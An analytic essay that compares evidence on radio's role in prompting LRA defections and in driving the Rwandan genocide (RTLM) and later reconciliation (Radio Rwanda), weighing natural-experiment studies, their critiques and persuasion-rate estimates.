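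The other evidence is much less favourable. According to Crisis Tracker figures cited by Lancaster and Cakaj, at least seven of the 25 Ugandans who left the LRA in 2012 (28%) had heard the messages on the radio, compared with 89% in the Conciliation Resources study. Part of the gap may be due to who was asked. Conciliation Resources was studying the return of LRA commanders, the people Kony allowed to own radios, and many were near home, within range of stations in their own language.

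The anthropologist Tim Allen, who had followed the LRA for many years, told Ross that people vastly overstated the role of radio. In 2005 Allen and Mareike Schomerus had studied the reception centres where returnees stayed after leaving the bush. Hardly anyone they asked had heard of the amnesty while still with the LRA. They also found that centre staff taught returnees how to talk about their experiences, so some returnees may have learned to credit the radio, or thought that doing so would get them a better aid package. An Invisible Children staff member told Ross in reply that fighters could ignore the amnesty and still respond to the assurance of a safe place to surrender. This is a fair point, but it does not answer the doubt about whether ordinary fighters could listen at all.

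Researchers interviewed only people who left the LRA, so even honest answers cannot show on their own how much the messages increased defection. Suppose the LRA has 200 members, 160 of whom hear the messages, and 20 people leave for reasons unrelated to radio. On average, 16 of those 20 will have heard the messages. A survey would then find that 80% of returnees had heard them, although the messages had persuaded nobody to leave. To estimate an effect, a researcher would also need to know how many of the people who stayed had heard the messages. Asking returnees whether the messages influenced them does not solve this, since someone who left because of hunger may sincerely remember the messages as the reason.

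Accounts from people captured by soldiers give a partial view of those who stayed. Lillian Atong, one of the abducted girls Kony took as wives, was nursing a nine-month-old son when the Ugandan army found her in 2005. Selva reports that friends who had escaped had urged her on the radio to come home. She had stayed, and she expected the soldiers to shoot her when they caught her. Selva also reports that the broadcasts persuaded some fighters not to resist capture, an effect that would not show up in a count of voluntary returnees.

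Some returns were not really the returnees' own decision. In March 2013, 28 women and children came out of the LRA near Digba in Congo. Invisible Children reported that they had defected and had listened to the shortwave programmes from Kampala, but Lancaster and Cakaj record that LRA commanders in the Central African Republic ordered their release. The women and children may well have heard the programmes, but the commanders decided whether they could go home. The messages could still have mattered if the commanders were listening too, but the women's testimony cannot show that.

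### Hunger, soldiers and the chance to slip away

Others think fighters leave mainly under military pressure. In *Can Radios Stop the Lord's Resistance Army in Congo?*, an Invisible Children staff member told Ross that defections hardly happen where the LRA does not feel threatened, because fighters get their chance to escape when a group is on the move. In northern Uganda, the largest wave of returns came in the early to mid-2000s, when the army was on the offensive and the stations were also broadcasting more. Ross, who describes himself as "on team radio", concedes that this makes the two causes hard to separate.

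Lancaster and Cakaj's interviews support a weaker version of this view. Almost everyone who had escaped in the previous year did so while fetching food, wood or water, or after dropping out of a march, rather than during a battle. All 15 who had left since mid-2012 said that Ugandan soldiers had not pursued them for more than a year beforehand, but fear of meeting the army had still kept their groups moving and hungry. Three other fighters walked away from a settled camp in Kafia Kingi, a disputed enclave between Sudan and South Sudan, where they faced no military pressure. They left mainly because Kony had decided to execute three mid-level commanders.

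These accounts suggest that hunger, exhaustion and fear of Kony wore people down over months, and that the messages strengthened an existing wish to leave. Soldiers made it easier to slip away by scattering the groups. One fighter said he left after hearing on the radio that an African Union force had deployed nearby, which was ordinary news, not an appeal to come home.

The surge in defections in 2014 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. An army account reproduced by Invisible Children lists more than 240 defections from January 2012 onwards, over 80 of them between July and September 2014. About a third therefore came in three of the 33 months. The account also lists 515,000 leaflets, 19 loudspeaker flights and 20 radio messages in the second half of 2014, and attributes much of the surge to the defection of a senior commander, Sam Opio. Steady broadcasting does not easily explain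 such a sudden increase, though it could have prepared people to follow a commander out.

### From "returnees" to "defectors"

Ross's article *Encouraging Rebel Demobilization by Radio in Uganda and the D.R. Congo* describes how foreign organisations took over a practice that had begun on Ugandan local radio and ran it with armies. He objects to this as a militarisation of humanitarian work. He says the vocabulary changed from about 2011, with "returnees" becoming "defectors" and leaflets becoming "defection fliers". By 2013, Invisible Children had a department for "Counter LRA Initiatives", and one of its managers said the charity did not claim to be neutral.

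The change of name mattered because a returnee is someone who has finished with the war, while a defector may be expected to fight for the other side. Seven of Kony's bodyguards, some of whom he had taken as children, shot at his house, fled to an American base and helped US forces look for him. Ross asks whether someone who leaves one armed group and goes straight back into the forest with another has really come home. Lancaster and Cakaj report that more than 100 former LRA members were serving in the Ugandan army by February 2011. Every man they interviewed said the army had asked him to join. Recruiters promised salaries they could not legally pay, since most of the men had too little schooling to enlist formally.

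The military connection probably made the messages less credible. Fear of the Ugandan army was one of the main reasons fighters stayed in the bush, and when people who responded to the broadcasts were recruited into that army, commanders could truthfully warn others about it. But the evidence doesn't show that fewer people left as a result. The 2014 surge in defections came while American soldiers were deeply involved in the campaign, which is evidence against the idea that their involvement ruined it.

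### What the broadcasts did to civilians

Civilians could hear the broadcasts too, and many distrusted them. The programmes were often in Acholi, which the Zande villagers of Congo and South Sudan did not understand, and people suspected that the broadcasts contained directions for the LRA. Someone in Congo told Ross of a rumour that the Ugandan army was using them to coordinate attacks on villages. Because of this distrust, Radio RTK in Dungu spent months explaining the programmes to its listeners before it aired any in Acholi.

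Rigterink and Schomerus (2017), in *The Fear Factor is a Main Thing*, studied civilians in South Sudan's Western Equatoria State, using differences in a radio station's signal strength. People with more exposure to the station were more afraid of LRA attacks and relied more on the arrow boys, a local militia. The Monkey Cage's summary of the research, *It's not just fake news even real news can warp political perceptions* (2017), explains that people judge an event more likely when they can easily recall an example. Constant reminders of the LRA kept people afraid even where there were no fighters nearby.

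The study measured exposure to a whole station, including its news, so it does not show how much of the fear came from the defection messages. It also shares the Rwandan experiment's problem of having few groups, since its 433 people came from only ten villages. It is also unclear whether support for the militia is a bad outcome. The researchers consider it damaging to the state, whereas Lancaster and Cakaj credit the arrow boys with making much of the area safe enough to farm. But American advisers were then trying to persuade the militia to accept surrenders instead of attacking, and the villagers' fear is unlikely to have helped.

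The messages also put particular towns at risk. From late 2012 American advisers and Invisible Children set up "safe reporting sites", towns where LRA members could surrender. Near Mboki, in the Central African Republic, a group including two Ugandan fighters received leaflets from cattle herders and surrendered with the help of residents. But naming a town on the radio also let the LRA know which communities were cooperating with its enemies. The sites therefore needed soldiers to protect them, and those soldiers could also endanger civilians. Ross quotes a UN finding that Congolese soldiers committed 48% of incidents against civilians in 2011, compared with 17% for the LRA. He also wonders how freely a town could refuse to take part when the people asking were also providing its protection or aid.

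### Whether the promises held

Ugandan soldiers generally did not kill or beat people who surrendered, so the broadcasters' most important promise was largely true. Amnesty was less dependable. In May 2012 Uganda's interior minister failed to renew the part of the law that allowed the Amnesty Commission to grant amnesty. Until the government restored the provision in May 2013, the commission could offer only a letter of introduction, which gave no protection from prosecution. Even before the lapse, many returnees never received their certificates, and army officers used the lack of one to push men into enlisting.

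Thomas Kwoyelo's case showed publicly that the amnesty had limits. The army captured Kwoyelo, a mid-level commander, in 2009, and the government blocked his amnesty certificate so that it could try him. Lancaster and Cakaj urged broadcasters to discuss the prosecution on air, because LRA members had probably heard about it on the news and would notice if the programmes hid it. In 2024 a Ugandan court convicted Kwoyelo of 44 offences and sentenced him to 40 years in prison. He had not surrendered, so prosecutors could argue that his trial broke no promise to people who came out willingly, but a fighter deciding whether to trust the radio might not have made that distinction.

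The LRA abducted Dominic Ongwen as a child, and he became one of the five commanders whom the International Criminal Court (ICC) indicted. In 2013 Lancaster and Cakaj proposed a campaign aimed directly at him that would explain that his abduction might reduce his punishment and that the court had no death penalty. He surrendered in January 2015, and military officials had him record an appeal to his fighters. American soldiers later said that hearing him or other defectors had convinced many people that it was safe to leave. Ongwen was sent to The Hague, and in 2021 the ICC convicted him of 61 crimes and sentenced him to 25 years, taking his abduction into account.

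In *Could one of Kony's abductees trigger his downfall?*, Cakaj and Ronan argued that broadcasters must explain that Ongwen's transfer was exceptional, or Kony would exploit it. It was exceptional, since the ICC had no warrants for ordinary fighters. But the explanation complicated a simple promise of safety, and using a recording of a man facing trial to tell fighters that defecting was safe gave them reason to doubt the next recording.

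For most returnees, poverty was a more immediate problem than prosecution. Three women who left the LRA in Congo with a baby in February 2013 appeared before the Ugandan press with officials who promised support. In mid-April they were still in a crumbling army facility, without help. One former fighter asked his interviewers whether someone who had returned to nothing and wished he were back in the bush would go on the radio to call others home. The campaign relied on returnees to speak on air, so neglecting them could also leave it short of credible speakers.

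Some people left the LRA without going home. Matheson (2022), in *Lord's Resistance Army Culture Provides Opening to Prevent Attacks*, attributes a rise in violent looting to former members who expected hostility in their own communities and stole to survive. If this was already happening between 2008 and 2015, former members may have done some of the extra looting in the natural experiment.

Years of defections did not end the LRA quickly. In early 2016, according to Cakaj and Ronan, its groups abducted 220 civilians in six weeks in the eastern Central African Republic and may have been training a new generation of fighters. Kony himself never defected. In November 2025 ICC judges confirmed 39 charges against him in his absence, but the court cannot try an absent defendant, so the trial cannot begin until he is arrested or surrenders.

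## Natural experiments on Rwandan radio: hate broadcasts in 1994 and state broadcasts afterwards

Before Armand and colleagues applied the method to the LRA, an economist had used the way hills block radio signals to study broadcasts in Rwanda. Two studies there cover stations with opposite messages. RTLM called for the killing of Tutsi in 1994. Radio Rwanda, the state station, has told listeners since about 2003 that they are all Rwandans. In 2003 Paul Kagame, whose rebel movement had ended the genocide, won the first presidential election held after it.

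### RTLM and participation in the genocide

RTLM had a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe, in the north-west, and a 100-watt one in Kigali, the capital. Its broadcasters appealed to listeners' interests as well as their hatred. They told Hutu that the Tutsi were about to take over and that the government would not punish anyone who killed Tutsi or took their property. They also treated Hutu who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. This threat was believable because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutu who opposed the campaign.

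In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), Yanagizawa-Drott examined whether more people took part in the violence where RTLM's signal was better. He used an engineering model to predict which 90-metre squares of the country the signal reached, then calculated the share of each village it covered, which was only about a tenth in the median village. His sample includes 1,065 of Rwanda's 1,513 villages. He left out the others mostly because he could not match their names across records.

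Nobody has reliable death counts for every village, so he measured participation by how many people the gacaca courts prosecuted in each village. About 77,000 people faced charges for organised violence, which he calls militia violence, and about 433,000 others for violence outside any armed group, which he calls individual violence.

His main equation is

log(*h*ᵢ) = β*r*ᵢ + π*X*ᵢ + γ + *u*ᵢ

where *h* is the number of people prosecuted in village *i*, *r* is the share of the village with a signal, and *u* is again the unexplained remainder. *X* controls for anything else that affects reception, such as the village's altitude and its distance from the transmitter. The term γ controls for whatever the villages of one commune, the larger unit they belonged to, had in common, so the equation compares villages in the same commune whose reception differs because of the hills.

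The estimates of β lie between 0.48 and 0.53, so a fully covered village had 62% to 69% more prosecutions than one with no signal. Few villages were fully covered. A one-standard-deviation difference in coverage, about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12% to 13% more prosecutions.

Radio Rwanda's programmes in 1994 were much less extreme than RTLM's, and its signal had no detectable effect on prosecutions, so radio reception alone doesn't explain the RTLM result. Prosecutions could undercount the violence where more people died, because fewer witnesses survived, but that would make the estimate of RTLM's effect too low. Yanagizawa-Drott also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000 that recorded how many of a woman's children had died. Women in villages with RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, which is consistent with killers in 1994 having targeted males more than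 females.

Most of the effect on militia violence came from radio coverage in neighbouring villages. A village had about 48% more militia violence if coverage among people living within 10 kilometres was one standard deviation (18 points) higher. Coverage further away made no difference, and individual violence did not spill over. Errors in the coverage map could create a false spillover, because coverage in neighbouring villages would then help predict a village's own reception. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that such errors would produce a coefficient of about 0.16. His estimate was 2.04, with a 95% confidence interval starting at 0.53.

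Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that about 51,000 fewer people would have taken part in the genocide if RTLM had had no coverage anywhere, a number equal to 9.9% of all those prosecuted. RTLM accounted for 29% of militia violence, or about 22,000 people, and he attributes some 16,000 of them to spillover. It accounted for 6.5% of individual violence.

These are numbers of participants. Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of about 50,000 deaths assumes that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative. The true number could be higher, because militias and other armed groups probably did most of the killing. If they did half of it, the same percentages would attribute about 18% of deaths to RTLM (half of 29% plus half of 6.5%). The true number could also be much lower, because attackers usually came in groups, which averaged 116 people in one study he cites, and a group a tenth smaller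 might have killed just as many.

The calculation also assumes that no other broadcaster would have filled the gap. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the UN peacekeepers, urged other countries at the time to jam the station's signal, but American officials decided against it. The US Defense Department had estimated the cost at about $4 million.

### Whether coverage measured listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that signal coverage is a poor guide to who was listening. He wrote the article as an employee of the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation that has publicised it.

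Danning draws on studies of how people listened to radio. In Zambia and Kenya, men carried portable radios to the fields. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in their neighbours' houses, and most of their fields are on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop listening to RTLM, then climbed down and told people what he had heard. People in two villages with 5% and 13% coverage may therefore have heard about the same amount of RTLM.

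Errors in measuring which villages could receive RTLM are a good reason to doubt the exact size of the effect, but they usually hide an effect instead of creating one. If people in villages recorded as having no signal were hearing RTLM, the estimate would be too low. The errors would create a false effect only if they were correlated with violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that the terrain may have influenced whether families lived on hillsides or in valley bottoms, but he does not show that this raised prosecutions where coverage was better.

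Movement between villages is a bigger problem for the spillover estimate. A man who walked to the next village to listen would count as spillover even though he had heard the broadcasts himself. The gacaca courts also tried people where the crime took place, so militia members who crossed into another village to hunt someone RTLM had named would add to that village's total without recruiting anyone there. The division between direct effects and spillover is therefore less certain than the overall estimate.

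Danning also tested whether radio coverage helps to predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random divisions of the data. The model correctly identified which of two villages had more prosecutions 64.4% of the time when it included radio coverage and 64.5% of the time when it did not. He concludes that coverage is probably too imprecise a measure of listening.

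However, a real effect of this size would barely improve the predictions. Differences between communes explain 72% of the variation in coverage, which leaves a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points within communes. By Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, a difference that large means only about 6% more prosecutions. The test shows that RTLM had little to do with which villages were the most violent, which is compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's figure of 10%.

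Danning also cites a 2017 analysis by Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. But comparing whole communes ignores the differences in reception that hills create between neighbouring villages. RTLM's coverage was best in the north, where fewer Tutsi lived and where the advancing rebels were ending the genocide, so a comparison of larger areas would tend to hide an effect.

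### Radio within a wider campaign

In *What Is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), the political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular belief that RTLM drove the genocide. He drew partly on interviews with 210 perpetrators, most of whom said that other people had recruited them face to face. The most extreme broadcasts also came after most of the killing. Straus doubts that RTLM directly started the violence across the country or mobilised most of those who took part, but he thinks it spurred on some hardliners, and that its effects mattered only within a wider context of violence. In the 2019 version of his study, published after Yanagizawa-Drott's article, he still credited radio with "some marginal and conditional effects", including attacks in and around the capital.

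The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a post on the political science site Good Authority, made this point about an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper. Comparing villages can show what the RTLM signal added, but it cannot disprove Straus's claim about context, because every village was in the same war and genocide, under the same government.

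Yanagizawa-Drott also found that RTLM's effect was about half as large where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was one standard deviation, or six percentage points, higher. Its effect on individual violence was weaker where Tutsi made up more of the population. Militia violence rose sharply only once a large part of a village had a signal.

Straus's interviews and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate disagree about the size of radio's effect, since 29% of militia violence is more than marginal. The interviews probably understate the radio's role, because a man whose neighbour recruited him would truthfully name the neighbour, even if the neighbour had acted because of RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott uses Straus's interviews to explain the spillover this way, arguing that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders and young men, who then recruited others. In another set of interviews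 he cites, killers recalled enthusiastic outsiders arriving from nearby hills and pressuring them to join in.

### Radio Rwanda and ethnic attitudes

Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, applied the same logic to Radio Rwanda. In 2013 and 2014 they tested 438 farmers from 52 villages, about half of whom lived where the station had a good signal. A research assistant who coded more than 50 hours of broadcasts found that Radio Rwanda was over five times as likely as private stations to speak positively of national identity. The station also aired the soap opera Musekeweya, so the study measures the combined effect of all its programmes, including official news.

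The researchers could not ask participants whether they were Hutu or Tutsi, so they asked about sources of income, including a government fund for genocide survivors that in practice is open only to Tutsi. They then measured ethnic attitudes in four ways.

In a memory test, interviewers showed each participant photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. Participants later matched the statements to the faces. Someone who confuses two Tutsi men with each other more often than a Tutsi man with a Hutu man has sorted the men by ethnicity, perhaps without meaning to. Random guessing would put about 43% of mistakes within the same group, because three of the seven wrong photographs show men of that group.

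Participants also chose partners from among strangers for a cooperative task, and answered a survey question about how much they trusted people from "other communities". In the fourth test, a trust game, each player received 600 Rwandan francs, about a day's wage, and decided how much to send to a partner. The researchers matched that amount, and the partner decided how much to send back.

| Measure | Average without a signal | Difference with a signal | Difference in standard deviations |
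|---|---|---|---|
| Memory mistakes within the same ethnic group | 86% | 10 to 13 points fewer | about 0.4 |
| Partners chosen from the other group | 42% | 16 points more | 0.54 |
| Trust in other communities (1 to 4) | 2.92 | 0.25 more | 0.35 |
| Francs sent privately to a partner from the other group | 325 | 149 more | 1.13 |

The signal made no reliable difference to trust within an ethnic group, so Radio Rwanda seems to have changed relations between groups, not trust in general. The memory test suggests that the change was limited. People in villages with a signal noticed ethnicity less, but they still made roughly three quarters of their mistakes within the same ethnic group, far above the 43% expected from guessing.

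The largest effect, in the trust game, is the least secure. Only 92 people played privately with a partner from the other group, and the model includes about 30 control terms, counting one for each district and interviewer. Before any adjustment, offers were lower in villages with a signal. They became higher only when Blouin and Mukand controlled for district and for distance to towns, roads and radio towers. Some adjustment is necessary because places near a transmitter differ from remote ones, but since adjusting reverses the result, the finding depends heavily on doing it correctly.

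The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In a follow-up phone survey of 154 participants, people in villages with a signal were 40 percentage points more likely to listen to Radio Rwanda regularly. Danning wanted this kind of check on actual listening for RTLM. If those extra listeners accounted for the whole 149-franc difference in offers, each would have sent about 370 francs more (149 divided by 0.4). Someone starting from the average of 325 would then have sent almost 700 francs, but the maximum was 600. Either the broadcasts also affected people who rarely listened, perhaps through conversation, or the estimate is too high.

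The survey question on trust has a different weakness. The researchers repeated each analysis with other thresholds for a usable signal, expecting the effect to be largest near the threshold where people could actually hear the station. The other measures mostly followed this pattern, but for the trust question they found fairly large effects even at thresholds that should not matter.

### Changed attitudes or fear of the authorities

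Rwandans have good reasons to appear free of ethnic prejudice. A law against "genocide ideology" is broad enough to cover laughing at someone's misfortune, and the ruling party has informants in the villages. People who seem prejudiced can lose access to cooperatives and government services, or go to jail. Scholars whom Blouin and Mukand cite therefore argue that reconciliation is a performance and that people hide their feelings to avoid the government's attention.

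To test this, the researchers randomly assigned some participants to a public version of the trust game, in which they wrote each offer on a poster board that others could see. In villages without a signal, offers to the other ethnic group were over 25% higher in public than in private, while in villages with a signal they were about the same. Blouin and Mukand suggest that Radio Rwanda made listeners' private behaviour match their public behaviour, so that they were no longer only pretending.

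But people in villages with a signal may not have believed that the private game was private. A station that speaks for the state could remind listeners that the state is watching, which would make them equally generous in both games. The difference between public and private offers in villages without a signal is also not reliable in every version of the analysis. Blouin and Mukand acknowledge the first problem, and found no difference between villages with and without a signal in how likely people were to report a broken contract to the authorities.

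The memory test is the best evidence against the objection that participants were pretending, because they would have seen it as a test of recall, with money for correct answers. Its effect of about 0.4 standard deviations is therefore more informative than the larger effect in the trust game. However, the test measures whether people notice ethnicity, not whether they like or trust the other group. A Hutu farmer could get used to ignoring ethnicity because it is dangerous to mention, and still not want a Tutsi son-in-law.

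The setting may have made all participants careful about their answers. The government approved the research in advance, and local political representatives supplied the lists from which the researchers drew participants. This was true in villages with and without a signal, so it would not by itself create a difference between them, but it makes it harder to know how people would answer in a freer country. Blouin and Mukand also have no evidence on whether the improvement would survive a change of president.

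### Reading the two studies together

Blouin and Mukand provide the strongest link between the studies by comparing the two stations in their own 52 villages. Villages that had received RTLM in 1994 had more genocide prosecutions, as Yanagizawa-Drott had found, while those that received Radio Rwanda did not. Two decades later, people in villages that received Radio Rwanda were less focused on ethnicity and more trusting, but RTLM reception in 1994 was not associated with any of the four measures. The sample is small and these estimates are imprecise.

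Either study's results alone might arise because villages with good reception differ from others in some lasting way, such as being better connected. But that would not easily explain why reception of the hate station was associated with killing and reception of the state station with trust. Together, the studies make it more likely that the content of the broadcasts mattered, although the stations also differed in other ways.

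| | RTLM | Radio Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before the outcome | About a year, including the genocide | About ten years of the unity message |
| Outcome | Prosecutions for violence | Tests and survey answers |
| Sample | 1,065 villages | 438 people in 52 villages |
| Spillover between villages | Measured | Not measured |
| Check on actual listening | None for individual villages | Phone survey of 154 people |
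| Role of the state | Encouraged killing and threatened those who refused | Punishes signs of ethnic prejudice |

The effects of the two stations are hard to compare. The 12% rise in prosecutions linked to RTLM measures participation in violence, while Radio Rwanda's effect of 0.4 standard deviations on a memory test measures a change in how people see strangers. No one knows how many people would refuse to join a mob because of such a change. RTLM's listeners also had only weeks, during a war, to decide whether to take part, whereas Radio Rwanda's listeners heard its message for years in peacetime.

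Both stations also had the state behind them. RTLM listeners learned what the men with weapons wanted and what might happen to Hutu who refused, while Radio Rwanda listeners learn what the government expects in a country where informants report to it. Neither study can separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of knowing what those in power will reward or punish. Paluck's experiment with Musekeweya comes closer to doing so, because she chose at random which communities heard it and which heard a health drama, and both groups lived under the same government and laws.

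## Comparing radio's lethal and protective effects

Radio seems to have drawn some Rwandans into killing in 1994 and persuaded some members of the Lord's Resistance Army to leave it between 2008 and 2015. The claim that persuasion can prevent killing as readily as it causes it could mean that the same exposure turns as many people away from violence as towards it, or that broadcasts do both through the same process, such as changing what people think their neighbours expect. It could also mean that hate and peace broadcasts succeed in the same circumstances, or that their effects are equally easy to undo. One of these can be true without the others. For example, two stations might influence equal numbers of people for unrelated reasons, and only one might do irreparable harm.

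### Size: the persuasion rate

Economists often compare messages by their persuasion rate, the share of unconvinced recipients whom a message moves. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, a review of research on consumers, voters, donors and investors, give the formula

f = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

T stands for the treatment group, which the campaign targets, and C for the control group. For each group, *y* is the share who do what the message urges, and *e* is the share who receive the message. The share who would do it without the message is y0. Researchers seldom observe y0, so they use yC instead, which works as long as few people in the control group heard the message or the effect is small.

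Dividing by eT − eC accounts for people the message never reached, and dividing by 1 − y0 accounts for people who needed no persuading. For example, if letters urging people to vote reach 10% of a group in which 80% would have voted anyway, and raise turnout by one percentage point, the rate is 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.20), or 50%. This means the letters persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

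In Paluck's illustration for Musekeweya, the share of people who reject the idea of marrying only within their group rises from 50% to 60%. If everyone in the Musekeweya communities heard the drama and nobody in the control communities did, the persuasion rate is 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. For dissent, a rise from 30% to 40% gives 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. The table lists these figures beside the rates that DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated for campaigns to get Americans to vote.

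| Campaign and behaviour | Without the message (yC) | With it (yT) | Difference in exposure (eT − eC) | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musekeweya: rejecting marriage only within the group | 50% | 60% | 100% (assumed) | 20% |
| Musekeweya: speaking up in disagreement | 30% | 40% | 100% (assumed) | 14% |
| Doorstep visits, New Haven, 1998: voting | 44.8% | 47.2% | 27.9% | 15.6% |
| Phone calls by a youth voting campaign, 2000: voting | 66.0% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 20.4% |
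| Mailed cards, New Haven, 1998: voting | 42.2% | 42.8% | 100% (assumed) | 1.0% |

Assuming full exposure makes a rate a lower bound. In the Rwandan experiment, about 89% of participants came to an average session, and allowing for that would raise both rates by roughly an eighth. The starting points matter more, and the researchers chose the 50% and 30% as illustrations rather than measuring them. The marriage result is a shift of 0.28 probits, which gives a persuasion rate of about 11% if 20% of people rejected the advice to begin with, and about 34% if 80% did. Both rates also describe a year of organised group listening, so they provide little evidence about people who heard the drama at home.

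The formula counts only net change. Imagine 100 listeners, half of them already convinced. If the drama wins over 15 of the unconvinced and puts off 5 of the convinced, the formula gives 20%, although the drama persuaded 30% of the people it could have persuaded. But *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the causal rate, which the paper defines as the probability that someone who would not have acted without the message acts on hearing it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message, the sender's motives and what the audience believed beforehand.

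For the defection messages, the formula is missing two numbers, the number of people who were in the LRA at any time in those eight years (*N*) and the share of them who heard the messages (*e*). According to the American Economic Association, the broadcasts accounted for 297 of the 2,073 returnees, so the other 1,776 would have come out anyway. The rate is therefore 297 / (*e* × (*N* − 1,776)), which is 13% if *N* was 4,000 and everyone heard the messages, or 49% if *N* was 3,000 and half of them did. Both values of *N* are guesses, and the study gives no way to choose between them.

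The main text of Yanagizawa-Drott's article on RTLM gives no persuasion rate because nobody collected figures on who was listening in each village, but some assumptions allow a rough estimate. The 510,000 people prosecuted made up about 7% of the population. If half the population were Hutu adults whom the station might have recruited, 14% of them took part, and about 12.6% would have done so without RTLM. Full coverage raised prosecutions by around 65%, which would bring the share to 20.8%. The persuasion rate is then (0.208 − 0.126) / 0.874, or 9%, if everyone in a covered village listened. If only 34% listened, the share of households that owned a radio in 1991, it is 28%.

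Musekeweya's persuasion rates of 14% and 20% fall inside that range, so they give no reason to think that hate radio persuaded Rwandans more easily than reconciliation radio did. They are also weak evidence that the two were equally persuasive, because RTLM's range is wide and its rate is based on the share of people facing charges for violence, while Musekeweya's is based on the share giving a particular answer to an interviewer.

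### A tenth of the perpetrators and a seventh of the returnees

Only the studies of RTLM and of the defection messages attribute a share of real events to radio.

| | RTLM | Defection messages |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About three months in 1994 | 2008 to 2015 |
| People counted | Those prosecuted for taking part in the genocide | Those who left the LRA willingly |
| Total | About 510,000 | 2,073 |
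| Attributed to radio | About 51,000 (10%) | 297 (14%) |
| Deaths in the period | At least 500,000 Tutsi | 3,137 recorded |
| Deaths attributed to radio | About 50,000 caused, if deaths rose in line with prosecutions | About 1,151 prevented |

An attributed share depends on how many people a signal reached as well as on how much it influenced them, so the 14% does not show that the protective messages were stronger. A broadcast that doubled participation in a tenth of a country and one that raised it by a tenth everywhere would each account for about 9% of the total. According to a 2009 draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, RTLM's signal covered about a fifth of Rwanda. The defection messages also at some point reached about a fifth of the map squares studied, but broadcasters had expanded stations where the LRA was active, and LRA groups kept moving, so the share of the LRA in range could have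 been far more than a fifth.

The studies also count acts that are not opposites, joining an attack and leaving the LRA. The opposite of joining an attack is refusing to join, and no study has estimated how many people refused because of something they heard on the radio. Most people who left the LRA had been abducted into it, so leaving did not usually reverse a decision to join.

Comparing deaths is more informative, but the result depends on whether the effect is measured as a proportion or in lives. As a proportion, the defection messages look more powerful, since they cut deaths by about 27% while RTLM added perhaps a tenth to the toll. In lives, RTLM's estimated effect is more than forty times larger. Most of that gap comes from the scale of the violence. In Rwanda a government was trying to exterminate the Tutsi, while the LRA had a few hundred fighters raiding villages for food.

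### Mechanism: joining a crowd and leaving alone

Paluck makes the best-known case that radio promotes and reduces violence through the same mechanism. Her results showed a gap between norms and beliefs, and scholars of the genocide found a similar gap among killers. She draws the "sobering" conclusion that normative pressure, from the media and other sources, can promote or restrain ethnic violence. She adds that a norm may have little effect until something in a particular situation, such as a neighbour, a policeman or a broadcast, brings it to mind.

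In a 2009 draft, Yanagizawa-Drott models how such pressure could produce killing. Each man decides whether to join an attack without being sure how much he will gain. He hears on the radio that the gain is high and knows that everyone else with a signal has heard the same thing, so he can revise his guess about what the others will do. Suppose each of ten men will attack only if he expects at least five others to join. A broadcast that only three of them can hear changes nothing, but one that all ten hear, and know that the others hear, may lead all ten to attack, even if none of them hates the Tutsi more than he did the day before.

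If attacks depend on coordination, radio coverage should have little effect until most of a village has a signal. If men instead stay at home when enough others are killing, each increase in coverage should have less effect than the last. In the draft of the 2014 article, Yanagizawa-Drott found almost no effect until coverage reached about 70% of a village, where participation jumped by about 70%. In the published article, the jump appears only for militia violence, and the margins of error are wide. Coordination is therefore a better explanation for the militias than for neighbours who killed on their own initiative.

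In the survey of 210 perpetrators that both versions cite, 85% said the radio had not led them to take part. The 15% who said it had were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence, so a station could have had a large effect even if it persuaded few men.

Unlike a man joining an attack, who was safer in a group, an LRA member planning to escape was safer if nobody knew. It did not help him that everyone had heard the same appeal, because his commander had heard it too. This need for secrecy fits the finding that the extra returnees came out alone or in pairs.

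Refusing to join a mob is more like joining one than defecting is. A man who objects in front of his neighbours takes a smaller risk if he expects others to back him, so a drama that makes dissent seem normal could discourage violence through the same expectations that RTLM used to encourage it. Musekeweya groups did object more than control groups when they discussed the stereo, though the numbers were small. Of the two campaigns, Musekeweya's mechanism is closer to RTLM's, but its researchers did not measure violence. Armand and colleagues did, but the broadcasts they studied encouraged defection, which is a private decision.

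RTLM promised impunity for killing, and the defection messages promised safety and amnesty for leaving. Both gave even listeners who cared only about their own safety a reason to act differently. Yanagizawa-Drott distinguishes this kind of influence, which changes beliefs about the consequences of an act, from emotional appeals that make people want the act itself. Both campaigns also appealed to emotion. RTLM called Tutsi cockroaches, and the defection messages had parents plead with their children to come home.

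This resemblance makes it harder to call the effects persuasion, because DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude payment and coercion from their definition. The formula above would count a man as persuaded if he joined because he believed RTLM's threats against Hutu who refused, even though he joined in large part because armed men could carry out those threats.

### Conditions: power, rivals and what listeners already wanted

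RTLM spoke for the people who controlled its listeners' villages. Armies and governments also backed the defection messages, but they were far away through the forest, while the commander who would kill a fighter for leaving was only metres from him. The broadcasters could promise safety only once he had escaped. In this respect, the defection campaign worked in harder conditions, which makes its results more impressive.

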